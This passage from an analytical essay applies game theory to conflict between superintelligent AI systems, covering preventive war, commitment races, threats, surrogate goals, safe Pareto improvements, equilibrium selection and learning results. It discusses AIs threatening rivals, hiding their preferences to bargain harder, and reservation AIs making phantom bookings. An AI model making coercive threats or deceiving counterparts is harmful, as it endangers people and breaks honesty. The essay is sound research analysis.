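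If secrets cause wars, individual wars will be hard to predict. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke compared explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Someone who knew everything A knew in our example could say that war had a 25% chance, but not whether it would happen.

### Fighting before the balance of power changes

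A and B may also fight when they have no secrets, if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose the territory yields 1 unit of income per period, and a war would permanently reduce each side's expected income by 0.1 per period. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is growing quickly, so from the next period onward A's chance will be only 0.2.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 per period. To avoid a war, B can offer A the whole income of 1 for the current period. From the next period, however, B can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it never has to leave A more than 0.3. B might promise A 0.5 forever, but it would gain by breaking that promise once it had grown stronger.

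A's decision depends on its discount factor *d*, which is the value it places on a unit of income one period from now, relative to a unit now. Fighting is worth 0.5/(1 − *d*) to A. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.3*d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that A fights if

0.5 > 1 − 0.7*d*,

or if *d* is above about 0.71. This assumes that B will be as generous as it can credibly promise to be. If A expected B to leave it only 0.1, the amount A could get by fighting later, it would fight now if *d* was above about 0.56.

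Patience often makes cooperation easier, because patient agents care more about future retaliation. Here it makes cooperation harder. An impatient A would take the 1 and accept its later decline, but a superintelligence that expected to exist for millions of years might care about next year's income almost as much as this year's.

Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power like this one. If A's chance fell by 0.1 per period over four periods, B could hand over all the income during those periods, and A would fight at once only if *d* were above about 0.92. The total size of the shift matters too. If A's chance eventually fell to 0.45 instead of 0.2, B could credibly promise A up to 0.55, and even a very patient A would prefer peace.

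In the original example, A would attack even if it were certain that B never would. In Fearon's words, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept". Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that believing a rival will soon be able to take over the world is a reason to strike first, even if such a takeover is impossible.

B might avoid the war by giving away part of its new strength. European states sometimes did this when they gained territory, by letting their rivals make gains too. For example, B could transfer enough computers and power stations to A to keep A's chance of winning at 0.45.

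But transfers can also cause a war if they would strengthen the recipient too much. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to demand more, and a destructive war followed. Superintelligences could similarly bargain over computers and energy that they would also use to fight. Powell found that small transfers need not lead to war if each has only a small effect on who would win. If war destroyed a fifth of the territory's value, a single concession would have to raise the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

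### Would greater intelligence prevent these wars?

An optimistic view is that superintelligences would estimate the result of a war and make a deal that reflected it instead of fighting. In the first example, A and B would agree that A had a 60% chance of winning, and A might get about 60% of the territory. If B had a secret weapon, A could promise B a larger share, provided that a reliable procedure confirmed the weapon existed. They might even merge, so that neither had to trust the other afterwards.

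Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, takes these possibilities seriously but argues that greater capability would not guarantee peace. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other and report back only the facts needed for a deal. One AGI could then prove its strength without revealing how its weapon worked. In theory, agents that can disclose secrets on such conditions and bind themselves to agreements always have a peaceful equilibrium available.

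Real agents might not have these abilities when they need them. An AI might be able to start a destructive war long before it could redesign itself to be readable or understand a rival's inner workings. Even if it could make itself readable, a rival might pull ahead while it did so. Some limits may also remain at any level of intelligence. The only way to find out how willing a complex civilisation is to fight might be to run simulations of it that take a great deal of computing power, and its rivals might never be sure that they had seen everything relevant. Clifton adds that partial progress could make matters worse. For example, an agent that became better at making credible commitments might use them to make more threats.

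If a war lasts long enough for the two sides to learn about each other, secrets probably matter less than lack of trust. Powell cites Fearon's later finding that after a few years of civil war, the fighters usually know each other's abilities and determination well. Yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. An inability to trust any settlement might explain why those wars continued, but ignorance doesn't. Superintelligences could presumably learn about each other much faster than human armies do, but even a short war between them might be catastrophic.

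*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* studies states racing to build superintelligence, and it also puts more weight on commitment problems than on secrets. The danger may be greatest early on for superintelligences too. If their abilities are growing quickly, the balance of power may shift sharply just when they are worst at verifying each other's promises.

The agents' goals also affect the size of the bargaining range, because it depends on how bad each agent considers war to be. An agent that welcomed its rival's losses would consider war less bad. Clifton thinks extreme spite is unlikely, but says milder forms would leave fewer acceptable deals. Developers could accidentally create such motives by training AI systems to beat their opponents instead of to do well themselves. Such a system could gain by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's.

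### Racing to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments could let A and B escape wars that come from mistrust, but it also gives them a new way to start one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

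| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B can either swerve and get 1 or crash and get −9, so it swerves and A gets 5. B could do the same to A. Each therefore gains by committing first, but if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

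A and B can both be rational and still crash. Suppose both will swerve if neither binds itself by throwing out its steering wheel. If A believes there is a probability *q* that B has already thrown out its wheel, A's expected payoff is 5 − 14*q* from throwing out its own and 3 − 2*q* from keeping it. A does better by throwing it out if *q* is below one sixth. So if A and B each put the probability at one in ten, both throw out their wheels and they crash.

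Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem for AI systems in 2019, in *The Commitment Races problem*. He imagines two AGIs that think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish any bully severely. Their rules for what counts as a fair share differ slightly, so a demand that one considers reasonable is bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. Each would have benefited from learning more before committing, but also had a reason to commit first.

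One objection is that a superintelligence would see this disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that agents in the race gain by committing early, so they may do so before they are wise enough to choose good commitments. Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might do both more readily, because they could bind themselves just by changing their code, whereas a person who swears lifelong revenge usually has a chance to calm down.

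The case for the opposite view also has problems. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He still thought his proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

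Reading each other's code doesn't remove the problem, because A may have to commit before it can see B's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Clifton suggests that agents could attach a fallback to their commitments, agreeing to try a second bargaining procedure if their demands in the first are incompatible, and perhaps a third if the second fails.

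### Making failed bargaining less destructive

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints an expert representative, who can either send an army to demand the desert or hold back. If both representatives demand it, the countries fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, that representative's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1. Neither country knows how the representatives will play.

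The countries could order both representatives to leave their armies at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives would face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demanded the desert, there would be no war and each country would actually get 1. Every other outcome would be worth the same as before, so neither country could end up worse off.

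The countries don't need to agree on who deserves the desert, or even on how likely war was. If each representative would have demanded the desert one time in four, the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but both countries could safely accept it without knowing these numbers.

The method depends on the representatives obeying their orders. A representative who bargained using the real payoffs would always demand the desert, since their country would then get 1 instead of 0 if the rival also demanded it, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival held back. The countries must also be able to see each other's orders and make their own conditional on them. If one country disarmed and the other secretly kept its army, the armed country would get 5 and the disarmed one −5. The countries also have to assume that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same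 way.

Two superintelligences might use this method by agreeing to simulate any war they would otherwise fight and to accept the result. Another proposal is to give A's successor a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it cares about slightly more than A's real goal. B would then direct any threat at the surrogate, and A would lose nothing it originally valued if B carried out the threat. A's successor would have to take such threats as seriously as A would have taken threats against its real goal, or B would have no reason to redirect them.

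Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between the players make such improvements available in more games. In a version of Chicken where B can also concede completely, giving A 8 and itself 0, the players can halve every payoff in the original table and add 2.5. A crash then gives each of them −2 instead of −9. The driver who wins still gets 5, the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1, and each gets 4 if both swerve. Because every difference between payoffs is halved, going straight is worthwhile in exactly the same circumstances as before. To produce the 5 and 3, B concedes and A pays it 3 of the 8. When both choose to go straight, they hold a lottery that makes them crash five times in twelve. If the players can also sell outsiders a contract whose value depends on the result, such improvements exist in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary.

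Even when an improvement exists, A and B may not adopt it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that if failure becomes less harmful, B may bargain harder. A can insist that B make the same demands it would have made without the improvement, but A must then be able to check what those would have been. A and B might also prefer different improvements and have to settle that dispute too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. According to the Center, those results depend on what agents believe about rivals who refuse to take part, and on being able to verify how a rival would have behaved in other circumstances.

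Safe Pareto improvements therefore look most useful to agents that can already make binding commitments but disagree about what to demand. They help much less when A is declining and fights because B cannot make a believable promise. If B could commit to accepting a simulated result forever, it could probably also commit to giving A half the income forever.

### Attack, defence and distance

In the first example, A's chance of winning was 0.6 no matter who attacked. If surprise helps the attacker, each side needs a larger share to keep it from striking first. The table shows how this changes the range of peaceful splits when each side still loses 0.1 by fighting.

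| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | none |

In the last row, A can expect 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from a surprise attack, so it needs at least that much to stay at peace. B can expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from a surprise attack, so it will not let A have more than 0.55. Both would still prefer an enforceable deal to war, but without enforcement each would gain by breaking it. No peaceful split exists without enforcement when the difference between striking first and striking second is larger than the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

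Fearon compares rivals who can gain by striking first to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Superintelligences would be in a similar position if a first strike could permanently disable a rival, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of a race between attack and defence.

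Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out peace between states. European leaders in July 1914 thought attackers had a great advantage, but they had already been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages usually make war more likely by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error when they also keep secrets from each other. This evidence may not apply to superintelligences that invent new weapons every few months, since they might never have lived at peace with those weapons.

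Weapons that help the attacker may make war less attractive to agents that care most about survival. This could happen if the weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely without changing which side has the better chance.

Defence can take a lot of resources too, and Powell shows that this can lead to war even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose A and B must each spend 0.15 per period on defences to keep the peace, and the winner of a war would no longer need any. Peace then leaves them 0.7 per period to divide, but their expected payoffs from war add up to 0.8. No split of 0.7 can give both sides as much as they expect from war, so at least one would rather fight, unless they can merge or verifiably disarm.

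Distance could favour the defender if it gives warning of an attack. A fleet travelling ten light-years at half the speed of light would take 20 years to arrive. Light from its launch would arrive after ten, so a defender who saw it would have ten years to prepare. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about 37 days. The attacker would also have to plan using ten-year-old information.

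But the same distance would make disputes harder to settle. If A locked in a demand for 60% of the region between them, B would not learn of it for ten years and might lock in its own demand for 60% in the meantime. If A asked about B's weapons, it would wait 20 years for an answer, and the balance of power could have changed by then.

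## Which of the many possible equilibria would they reach?

If A and B avoid war, they may share a border for millions of years. Each can then respond to what the other did earlier, which is impossible when they play the border game only once. This lets them avoid mutual defection even if they can't read each other's code. But repetition also makes so many other outcomes possible that their number has become the main objection to forecasting with game theory.

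### How patience multiplies the equilibria

Suppose A and B play the border game once per period, each sees what the other did, and neither knows of a last period. Both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". If B keeps to the rule, it gets 3 per period, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*), where *d* is again B's discount factor. If B defects, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that B does at least as well by cooperating if

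3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*,

or if *d* is at least 0.5. The threat is believable, because once both have started to defect, neither gains by stopping alone.

The same threat can enforce many other arrangements. The table gives each side's long-run average payoff and the smallest discount factor at which neither side gains by breaking the arrangement.

| Arrangement | A's average | B's average | Smallest *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
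| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B take turns to defect alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| B always cooperates, A cooperates every other period | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The last arrangement is unfair to B, but B would get only 1 per period if it rebelled, so a patient B accepts it. If *d* were below about 0.23, the forecast would be easy, because A and B would defect in every period of every equilibrium. Cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by at least 1, and no possible later payoffs would make up for that loss to a player that impatient. At *d* = 0.9, all four arrangements are equilibria, along with infinitely many others.

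Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they all knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) set out its classical form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs that some mixture of their actions would produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the border game that lowest payoff is 1, so A's average can be anything from just above 1 to just below 4.33. The range is much the same in program games, where agents read each other's code. On a plot of every pair of averages that A and B could produce, equilibria fill two thirds of the area.

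Punishing a defector does the punisher no extra harm in the border game, but it may in other games. With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both inflict the punishment for a fixed number of periods, and start again if either fails to do so. With three or more players, they need a further condition that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment.

If the game had a known end date and each player were certain that the other was rational, the forecaster could predict the outcome. Both players would defect in the last period whatever had happened before, so neither could deter defection in the period before it by threatening to retaliate. They would therefore defect in that period too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that if each player suspects even slightly that the other may be irrational, a long but finite game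 can have nearly the same range of outcomes as an endless one. Which outcomes are possible depends on the kind of irrationality the players suspect, so the forecaster would need to know that.

Even agents with only one thing to settle can create repetition by dividing it into parts. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested this in 1956, and *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) illustrates it with the black hamlet, a reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Eggs take more energy to make than sperm, so a fish that laid all its eggs at once might find that its partner had none to offer in return. The two fish therefore take turns, each laying a few eggs at a time. A and B could similarly withdraw from a disputed region one strip at a time, but this approach fails if a single move can permanently disable the other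 side.

### Three ways to divide one unit

One might expect superintelligences at least to avoid waste. If A and B never settle for an outcome when another would be better for both, most of the equilibria are ruled out. The remaining payoffs range from 1 for A and 4.33 for B, through 3 each, to 4.33 for A and 1 for B. Their total is always between 5.33 and 6, so a forecaster could predict it quite closely while knowing very little about how A and B would share it.

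Bargaining theorists try to predict the shares. Suppose A and B must divide one unit of matter and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values its share *x* at *x*. B values the rest at √(1 − *x*), so a quarter of the unit is worth half as much to B as the whole. Three well-known bargaining rules would each divide the unit differently.

| Rule | A's share and payoff | B's share | B's payoff | Total payoff |
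|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 1.236 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 1.244 |
| Largest sum | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.250 |

John Nash's rule maximises the product of the two players' gains, here *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is two thirds. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet and proved in 1950 that only this rule meets them all. The conditions are that no other division is better for both players, that players in identical positions get identical payoffs, and that the division stays the same if either player's utility is measured in different units or if options the players would not have chosen are removed.

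Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to that last condition in 1975. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. In our example each could get a payoff of at most 1, so the rule makes the payoffs equal, and solving *x* = √(1 − *x*) gives A a share of 0.618. Now suppose A cannot use more than two thirds of the unit. Nash's rule still gives A 0.667, because A has lost only outcomes above the share it was already getting. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lowers A's share to 0.48, because the most A could get has fallen.

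Maximising the sum gives B a quarter, because anything beyond that is worth less to B than to A. A joint successor that weighted both utility functions equally would choose this division. But, as with a merger, the result depends on the units. If we doubled all of B's payoffs, giving B everything would maximise the sum, while the other two rules would still choose the same divisions as before.

All three rules give A more than half because B's needs are easier to satisfy. B therefore has a reason to hide how easily it is satisfied. If B convinced A that it, like A, valued each extra bit of matter as much as the last, both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would split the unit in half.

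Equilibrium alone does not determine which rule the players would use. Suppose A and B name their demands at the same moment and get nothing if the demands add up to more than one unit. Every division of exactly one unit is then an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. If A demands the 0.667 that Nash's rule gives it, and B demands the 0.382 that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives it, the total is 1.049 and both get nothing, even though each followed a respectable theory of fairness and their demands exceeded the unit by less than 5%.

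A different procedure can narrow the range. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that if two players take turns making offers, and both prefer to agree sooner, only one outcome does not rely on empty threats. When the offers come quickly and the players are equally patient, that outcome is close to Nash's division. But if A could make a single final offer, it could keep almost everything. A and B would therefore have to agree on a procedure first, and they would disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the division.

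### What might single out one equilibrium

Schelling noticed that people often coordinate well without any theory. In one of his experiments, two people each name a positive whole number and win a prize if they name the same one. Every number is an equilibrium, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that most people choose 1. The number 1 is a focal point, an option that stands out so that each player expects the other to expect it. Focal points may also arise in conflicts. If two countries would each mobilise only if the other held back, a tiny difference in what they stood to gain might lead both to expect the one with more at stake to mobilise.

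Focal points are hard to foresee by reasoning alone. Schelling compared the attempt to proving "by purely formal deduction" that a joke is bound to be funny, and he believed that experiments would be needed. Nobody can yet run them on superintelligences. If A and B both learned from human writing, they might share many human focal points, such as splitting things equally. An equal split also doesn't require either side to know the other's utility function. But two minds that had since redesigned themselves, or learned mostly from their own simulations, might find different things obvious.

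John Harsanyi and another economist, Reinhard Selten, hoped to replace such guesswork with a theory that picked one equilibrium in every game. Their 1988 book used two main criteria, higher payoffs and lower risk, which can conflict. Suppose seizing a peaceful neighbour's territory is worth 2.5 and the other payoffs in the border game stay the same. Mutual respect and mutual seizure are now both equilibria, and mutual respect gives each side 3 instead of 1. But if A thinks B is equally likely to respect the border or seize territory, A expects 1.5 from respecting the border and 1.75 from seizing. Respect is worthwhile only if A thinks B will respect the border with a probability above two thirds. Seizure is therefore the safer choice, even though mutual respect has the higher payoffs.

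Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the higher payoffs, but Harsanyi later changed his mind and proposed a theory that relied on safety instead. Talking would not necessarily help A and B in this game. A wants B to respect the border whatever A intends, because even if A seizes territory, it gets 2.5 from a peaceful neighbour and only 1 from a hostile one. A would promise to respect the border whether or not it meant to, so B would learn nothing from the promise.

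A published theory could still become a focal point if every agent expected the others to follow it, even if its arguments were unsound. A forecaster would then need to know which theory the agents had adopted, since they could equally well have adopted another.

Which equilibrium they reach may also depend on history. Suppose thousands of agents meet one another at random and play this version of the border game. If 70% of them respect borders, respecting has a slightly higher average payoff than seizing (2.1 against 2.05), so more agents switch to it. If only 60% do, seizing has the slightly higher payoff (1.9 against 1.8), and respect gradually disappears. A small early difference would therefore determine how all of them ended up behaving, and no agent could reverse the result alone.

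Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) worry about this kind of tipping in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They expect details such as the timing, scale and interface of an AI system's release to influence which equilibrium society reaches, and they warn that a bad one may be hard or impossible to leave. In their opening scenario, set in 2027, three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every system has done what its designers asked.

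Trivedi and colleagues describe cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. It can include competition, and it need not reach an equilibrium, since the equilibria move as the agents adapt. They call an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers train and test it as though the rest of the world would not react to it. They doubt that such a system could overcome this by trying to predict everyone's reactions. Its release creates a situation that past data do not cover, other agents may change their behaviour because they know it is predicting them, and the number of possible combinations grows too quickly to model.

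These are good reasons to distrust a prediction based only on past data, whether a human or a machine makes it. They are weaker evidence about superintelligences, because an agent trained in a fixed world could still learn from how others reacted after its release, and could negotiate with them. Trivedi and colleagues address current methods of building AI, but not how capable the resulting systems would be. If they are right, the developers' choice of method would affect which equilibria their systems later reached.

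### Agents that arrive with different expectations

Training could give A and B incompatible expectations. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, imagines two teams that each train a population of agents to behave fairly. Each population practises among its own members until its behaviour is stable and produces good results by some reasonable standard. The two populations will probably have settled on different equilibria, so agents from one could do disastrously against agents from the other, and testing either population by itself would not reveal the problem.

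Clifton's example is a version of Chicken with payoffs that favour the first player. The players could take turns getting their way, which would give the first an average of 1.75 and the second 0.5. They could instead adjust how often each gets its way so that their averages are equal. Or the second player could demand more because it can do the first more harm than the first can do to it. Patient players could sustain any of these as an equilibrium, but they may crash if they insist on different ones.

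The agents might also begin with different beliefs about each other. Suppose B threatens A, and A doesn't know whether B has bound itself to carry out the threat. A would lose 2 units by giving in and 10 if B carried out the threat, so A gives in only if it thinks the probability that B is committed is above 0.2. Suppose B believes A's estimate of this probability is 0.3, when it is actually 0.1. B commits itself because it expects A to give in, but A refuses, and B carries out a threat that leaves both worse off. If they had started from the same probability, and both had known this, B would have foreseen the refusal and not committed itself.

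Clifton suggests that developers could prevent these clashes by building a single agent together, or by agreeing in advance on how their agents will bargain and form beliefs in the most dangerous encounters. The developers could agree on a standard for judging how well a belief fits evidence that both agents have seen. Averaging the beliefs the agents report would not be enough, because A would gain by overstating its doubts about B's commitment.

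One commenter on the post replied that the problem arises only when agents don't know whom they are dealing with. Developers who could coordinate that thoroughly, the commenter argued, could deploy one agent or tell each agent exactly how its partner would behave. Another commenter answered that agents can know a lot about a partner and still fail to coordinate, because developers can't discuss every situation in advance.

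Superintelligences would presumably notice such a mismatch sooner than two simple trained programs would, and they could try to negotiate a common standard. Clifton's argument is therefore most convincing for agents that have already committed to their own standards, or that must act before they have time to compare them.

### Can rational agents learn what to expect?

A and B may start with wrong expectations that experience cannot correct, however rational they are. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that this can happen. Two days after the paper was published, Molloy (2001) posted its abstract to the Extropians mailing list, where the dispute over game theory had begun four years earlier.

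Their example is matching pennies played for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milkshake instead of money. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. They play every day and try to learn from the results. If A becomes sure that B will show tails, A will definitely show tails too. But if B is good at predicting A, it will foresee this and show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other correctly estimates the odds.

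Rational players almost never have a reason to choose at random. B is willing to do so only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose the history of play leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. B would be indifferent only if its payoffs happened to balance at exactly 0.127, and if those payoffs could have been any values within some range, the probability of that is zero. B therefore strictly prefers one side of the coin, and at least one player's prediction is wrong.

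The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium requires both players to choose at random among all their options. Each payoff changes by a small random amount once, before play begins, and each player learns only its own payoffs. If the players learn about each other only from the actions they observe, with probability 1 at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and their play does not come close to equilibrium.

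Superintelligences might escape some of these conditions. If A could read B's code or verify B's payoffs, it would have more evidence than B's past actions. In games where cooperation benefits the players, they may have no need to be unpredictable. Foster and Young also point out that an onlooker can predict the overall share of heads under some learning rules, because it approaches its equilibrium value even though the players never learn to predict each other's next move.

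Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. This condition is hard to meet, because A's best strategy depends on its beliefs about B, whose best strategy depends on its beliefs about A. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues constructed a very large set of strategies that meets it. The set includes every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the whole set. Agents that use it eventually play almost as an equilibrium requires, and agents that explore more do so even if they don't know at first what game they are in.

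Foster and Young's theorem does not apply to these agents, because their payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary tiny amounts. The agents also consult an idealised device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs that use the same oracle will do. The oracle can make heads and tails exactly equal in value, so that the players are willing to choose at random. A real computer could approximate the oracle's answers more and more closely, but there would be no way to tell how close it had come. The oracle also fixes in advance which of several consistent sets of beliefs all the players will hold. Two superintelligences from rival developers would first have to agree on which set to use, which is close to the problem Clifton described.

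### Why adjustment may not settle down

Players might reach an equilibrium without predicting each other, by repeatedly adjusting their behaviour in response to what happens. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied rules in which each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no such rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

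In one of their games, three players each choose between two options, and each wants to differ from the next player in the circle. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal odds. If an adjustment rule of this kind leads players to the equilibrium in every slightly altered version of the game, it must push them away from the equilibrium in the original.

The theorem covers smooth, continuous adjustment that depends on the present state and involves no randomness. Some rules reach equilibrium in particular kinds of games, including those where one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player that searched through all the possibilities could also find one. Hart and Mas-Colell note that simple rules can also lead to a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation.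 The theorem would not apply to superintelligences that told each other their payoffs truthfully, but B might lie about how much it values matter, for the reasons given earlier.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) describes a game in which no rule for adjusting strategies leads to the Nash equilibria in the strong sense that the paper requires, even if the players use everyone's payoffs. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that this result depends on a very demanding definition of success and on numerical coincidences that almost no games have. In games without such coincidences, one rule that works is to pick an equilibrium and move straight toward it.

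That rule only works if somebody can find the equilibrium. The most obvious method is to check every set of options that each player might choose among at random. If two players have 50 options each, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to check. Better methods are usually much faster, but nobody has found one that is fast for every game. Computer scientists have proved that a method that is fast for every two-player game would also quickly solve every problem in a large class called PPAD. Most of them believe that no fast method exists for the whole class, though nobody has proved this.

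Biggar and colleagues conjecture that learning faces the same obstacle. Under their conjecture, an adjustment rule whose steps are easy to calculate cannot lead to equilibrium in every game unless all of PPAD is easy. They proved this for the straight-line rule and reached similar conclusions for some other kinds of rule, but the general conjecture was still open in February 2026. They also showed that one common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

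These results concern the hardest games, and A and B may not be playing one. They can solve the border game by hand. Checking a proposed equilibrium is also much easier than finding one, because each player only has to see whether any other option would leave it better off. If A and B can choose which agreements to make, they may prefer simple ones that both can check. Computational difficulty matters more when agents with thousands of options meet without an agreement. Greater intelligence might not be enough for those agents to find an equilibrium, so a forecaster who assumed they had found one could be wrong.

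### What holds in every equilibrium

Even when a game has infinitely many equilibria, we can rule out any outcome that occurs in none of them. No equilibrium of the repeated border game gives A or B an average payoff below 1, which excludes a third of the pairs of averages they could produce. This prediction should hold even if they don't reach an equilibrium, because A can guarantee itself at least 1 per period by always defecting. If A understands the game, it will not accept less for long, whatever it believes about B.

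How far such a floor narrows the possible outcomes depends on what the agents can do to each other. If B could destroy A with little harm to itself, A could guarantee itself very little, and nearly every division would be possible. In the first example of a war over territory, A could expect 0.5 from fighting and B 0.3, so a forecaster could rule out any lasting settlement that gave A less than 0.5 of the territory or more than 0.7.

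An observer may also be able to predict the direction of a change without knowing the level. Suppose A discovers a way to get 0.3 by itself if the talks over the unit of matter fail. A's share rises from 0.667 to 0.767 under Nash's rule and from 0.618 to 0.733 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and stays at 0.75 if the players maximise the sum. An observer who did not know which of these rules A and B would use could still predict that a better fallback would not reduce A's share.

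## Would competition fix the outcome whatever the agents want?

The number of possible equilibria would matter less if competition eliminated all but a few kinds of agent. Biologists can often predict which traits will spread among bacteria from how much each trait helps them multiply, without any assumptions about expectations or strategy. The same kind of argument may apply to superintelligences. If some grow faster than others and pass on their habits, the fastest-growing kind will eventually control nearly all resources, whatever any of them intended.

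Suppose two groups start with equal resources. The savers reinvest all their gains and grow 5% per period. The spenders use a tenth of their gains on things they value for their own sake, such as art or the digits of pi, and so grow 4.5%. The savers' resources are ten times the spenders' after *n* periods, where

(1.05/1.045)ⁿ = 10,

which makes *n* about 480. After another 480 periods the ratio is 100. Even if the savers began with only a thousandth of all the resources, they would draw level after about 1,450 periods.

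To make this forecast, we need to know how fast each group grows but not why. The savers might love work, fear their neighbours or plan to spend everything later.

However, selection works only if habits persist. If more than about 0.48% of the savers' resources passed to agents with spending habits in each period, the savers' share would shrink even though they grew faster. Selection also requires room to grow. At 5% per period, a group that started with one star would need the resources of 100 billion stars, roughly a whole galaxy, after about 520 periods. If a period is a year, no group could reach them in time, because light takes around 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. Growth would therefore slow long before the savers had their tenfold lead. The savers could then gain mainly by taking the spenders' resources, and their success would depend on how well the spenders could defend them.

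### A race to the next star

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson used selection to predict how colonists would spread through space. He announced the paper that March on the Extropians list, where the dispute over game theory had begun seven months earlier. He hoped the paper might explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but its method applies to any colonists.

In the model, ships called seeds fly to "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Colonists differ in their values, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first takes them. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose ancestors advanced at the highest average speed they could sustain, and any who stopped to enjoy a star will be behind them.

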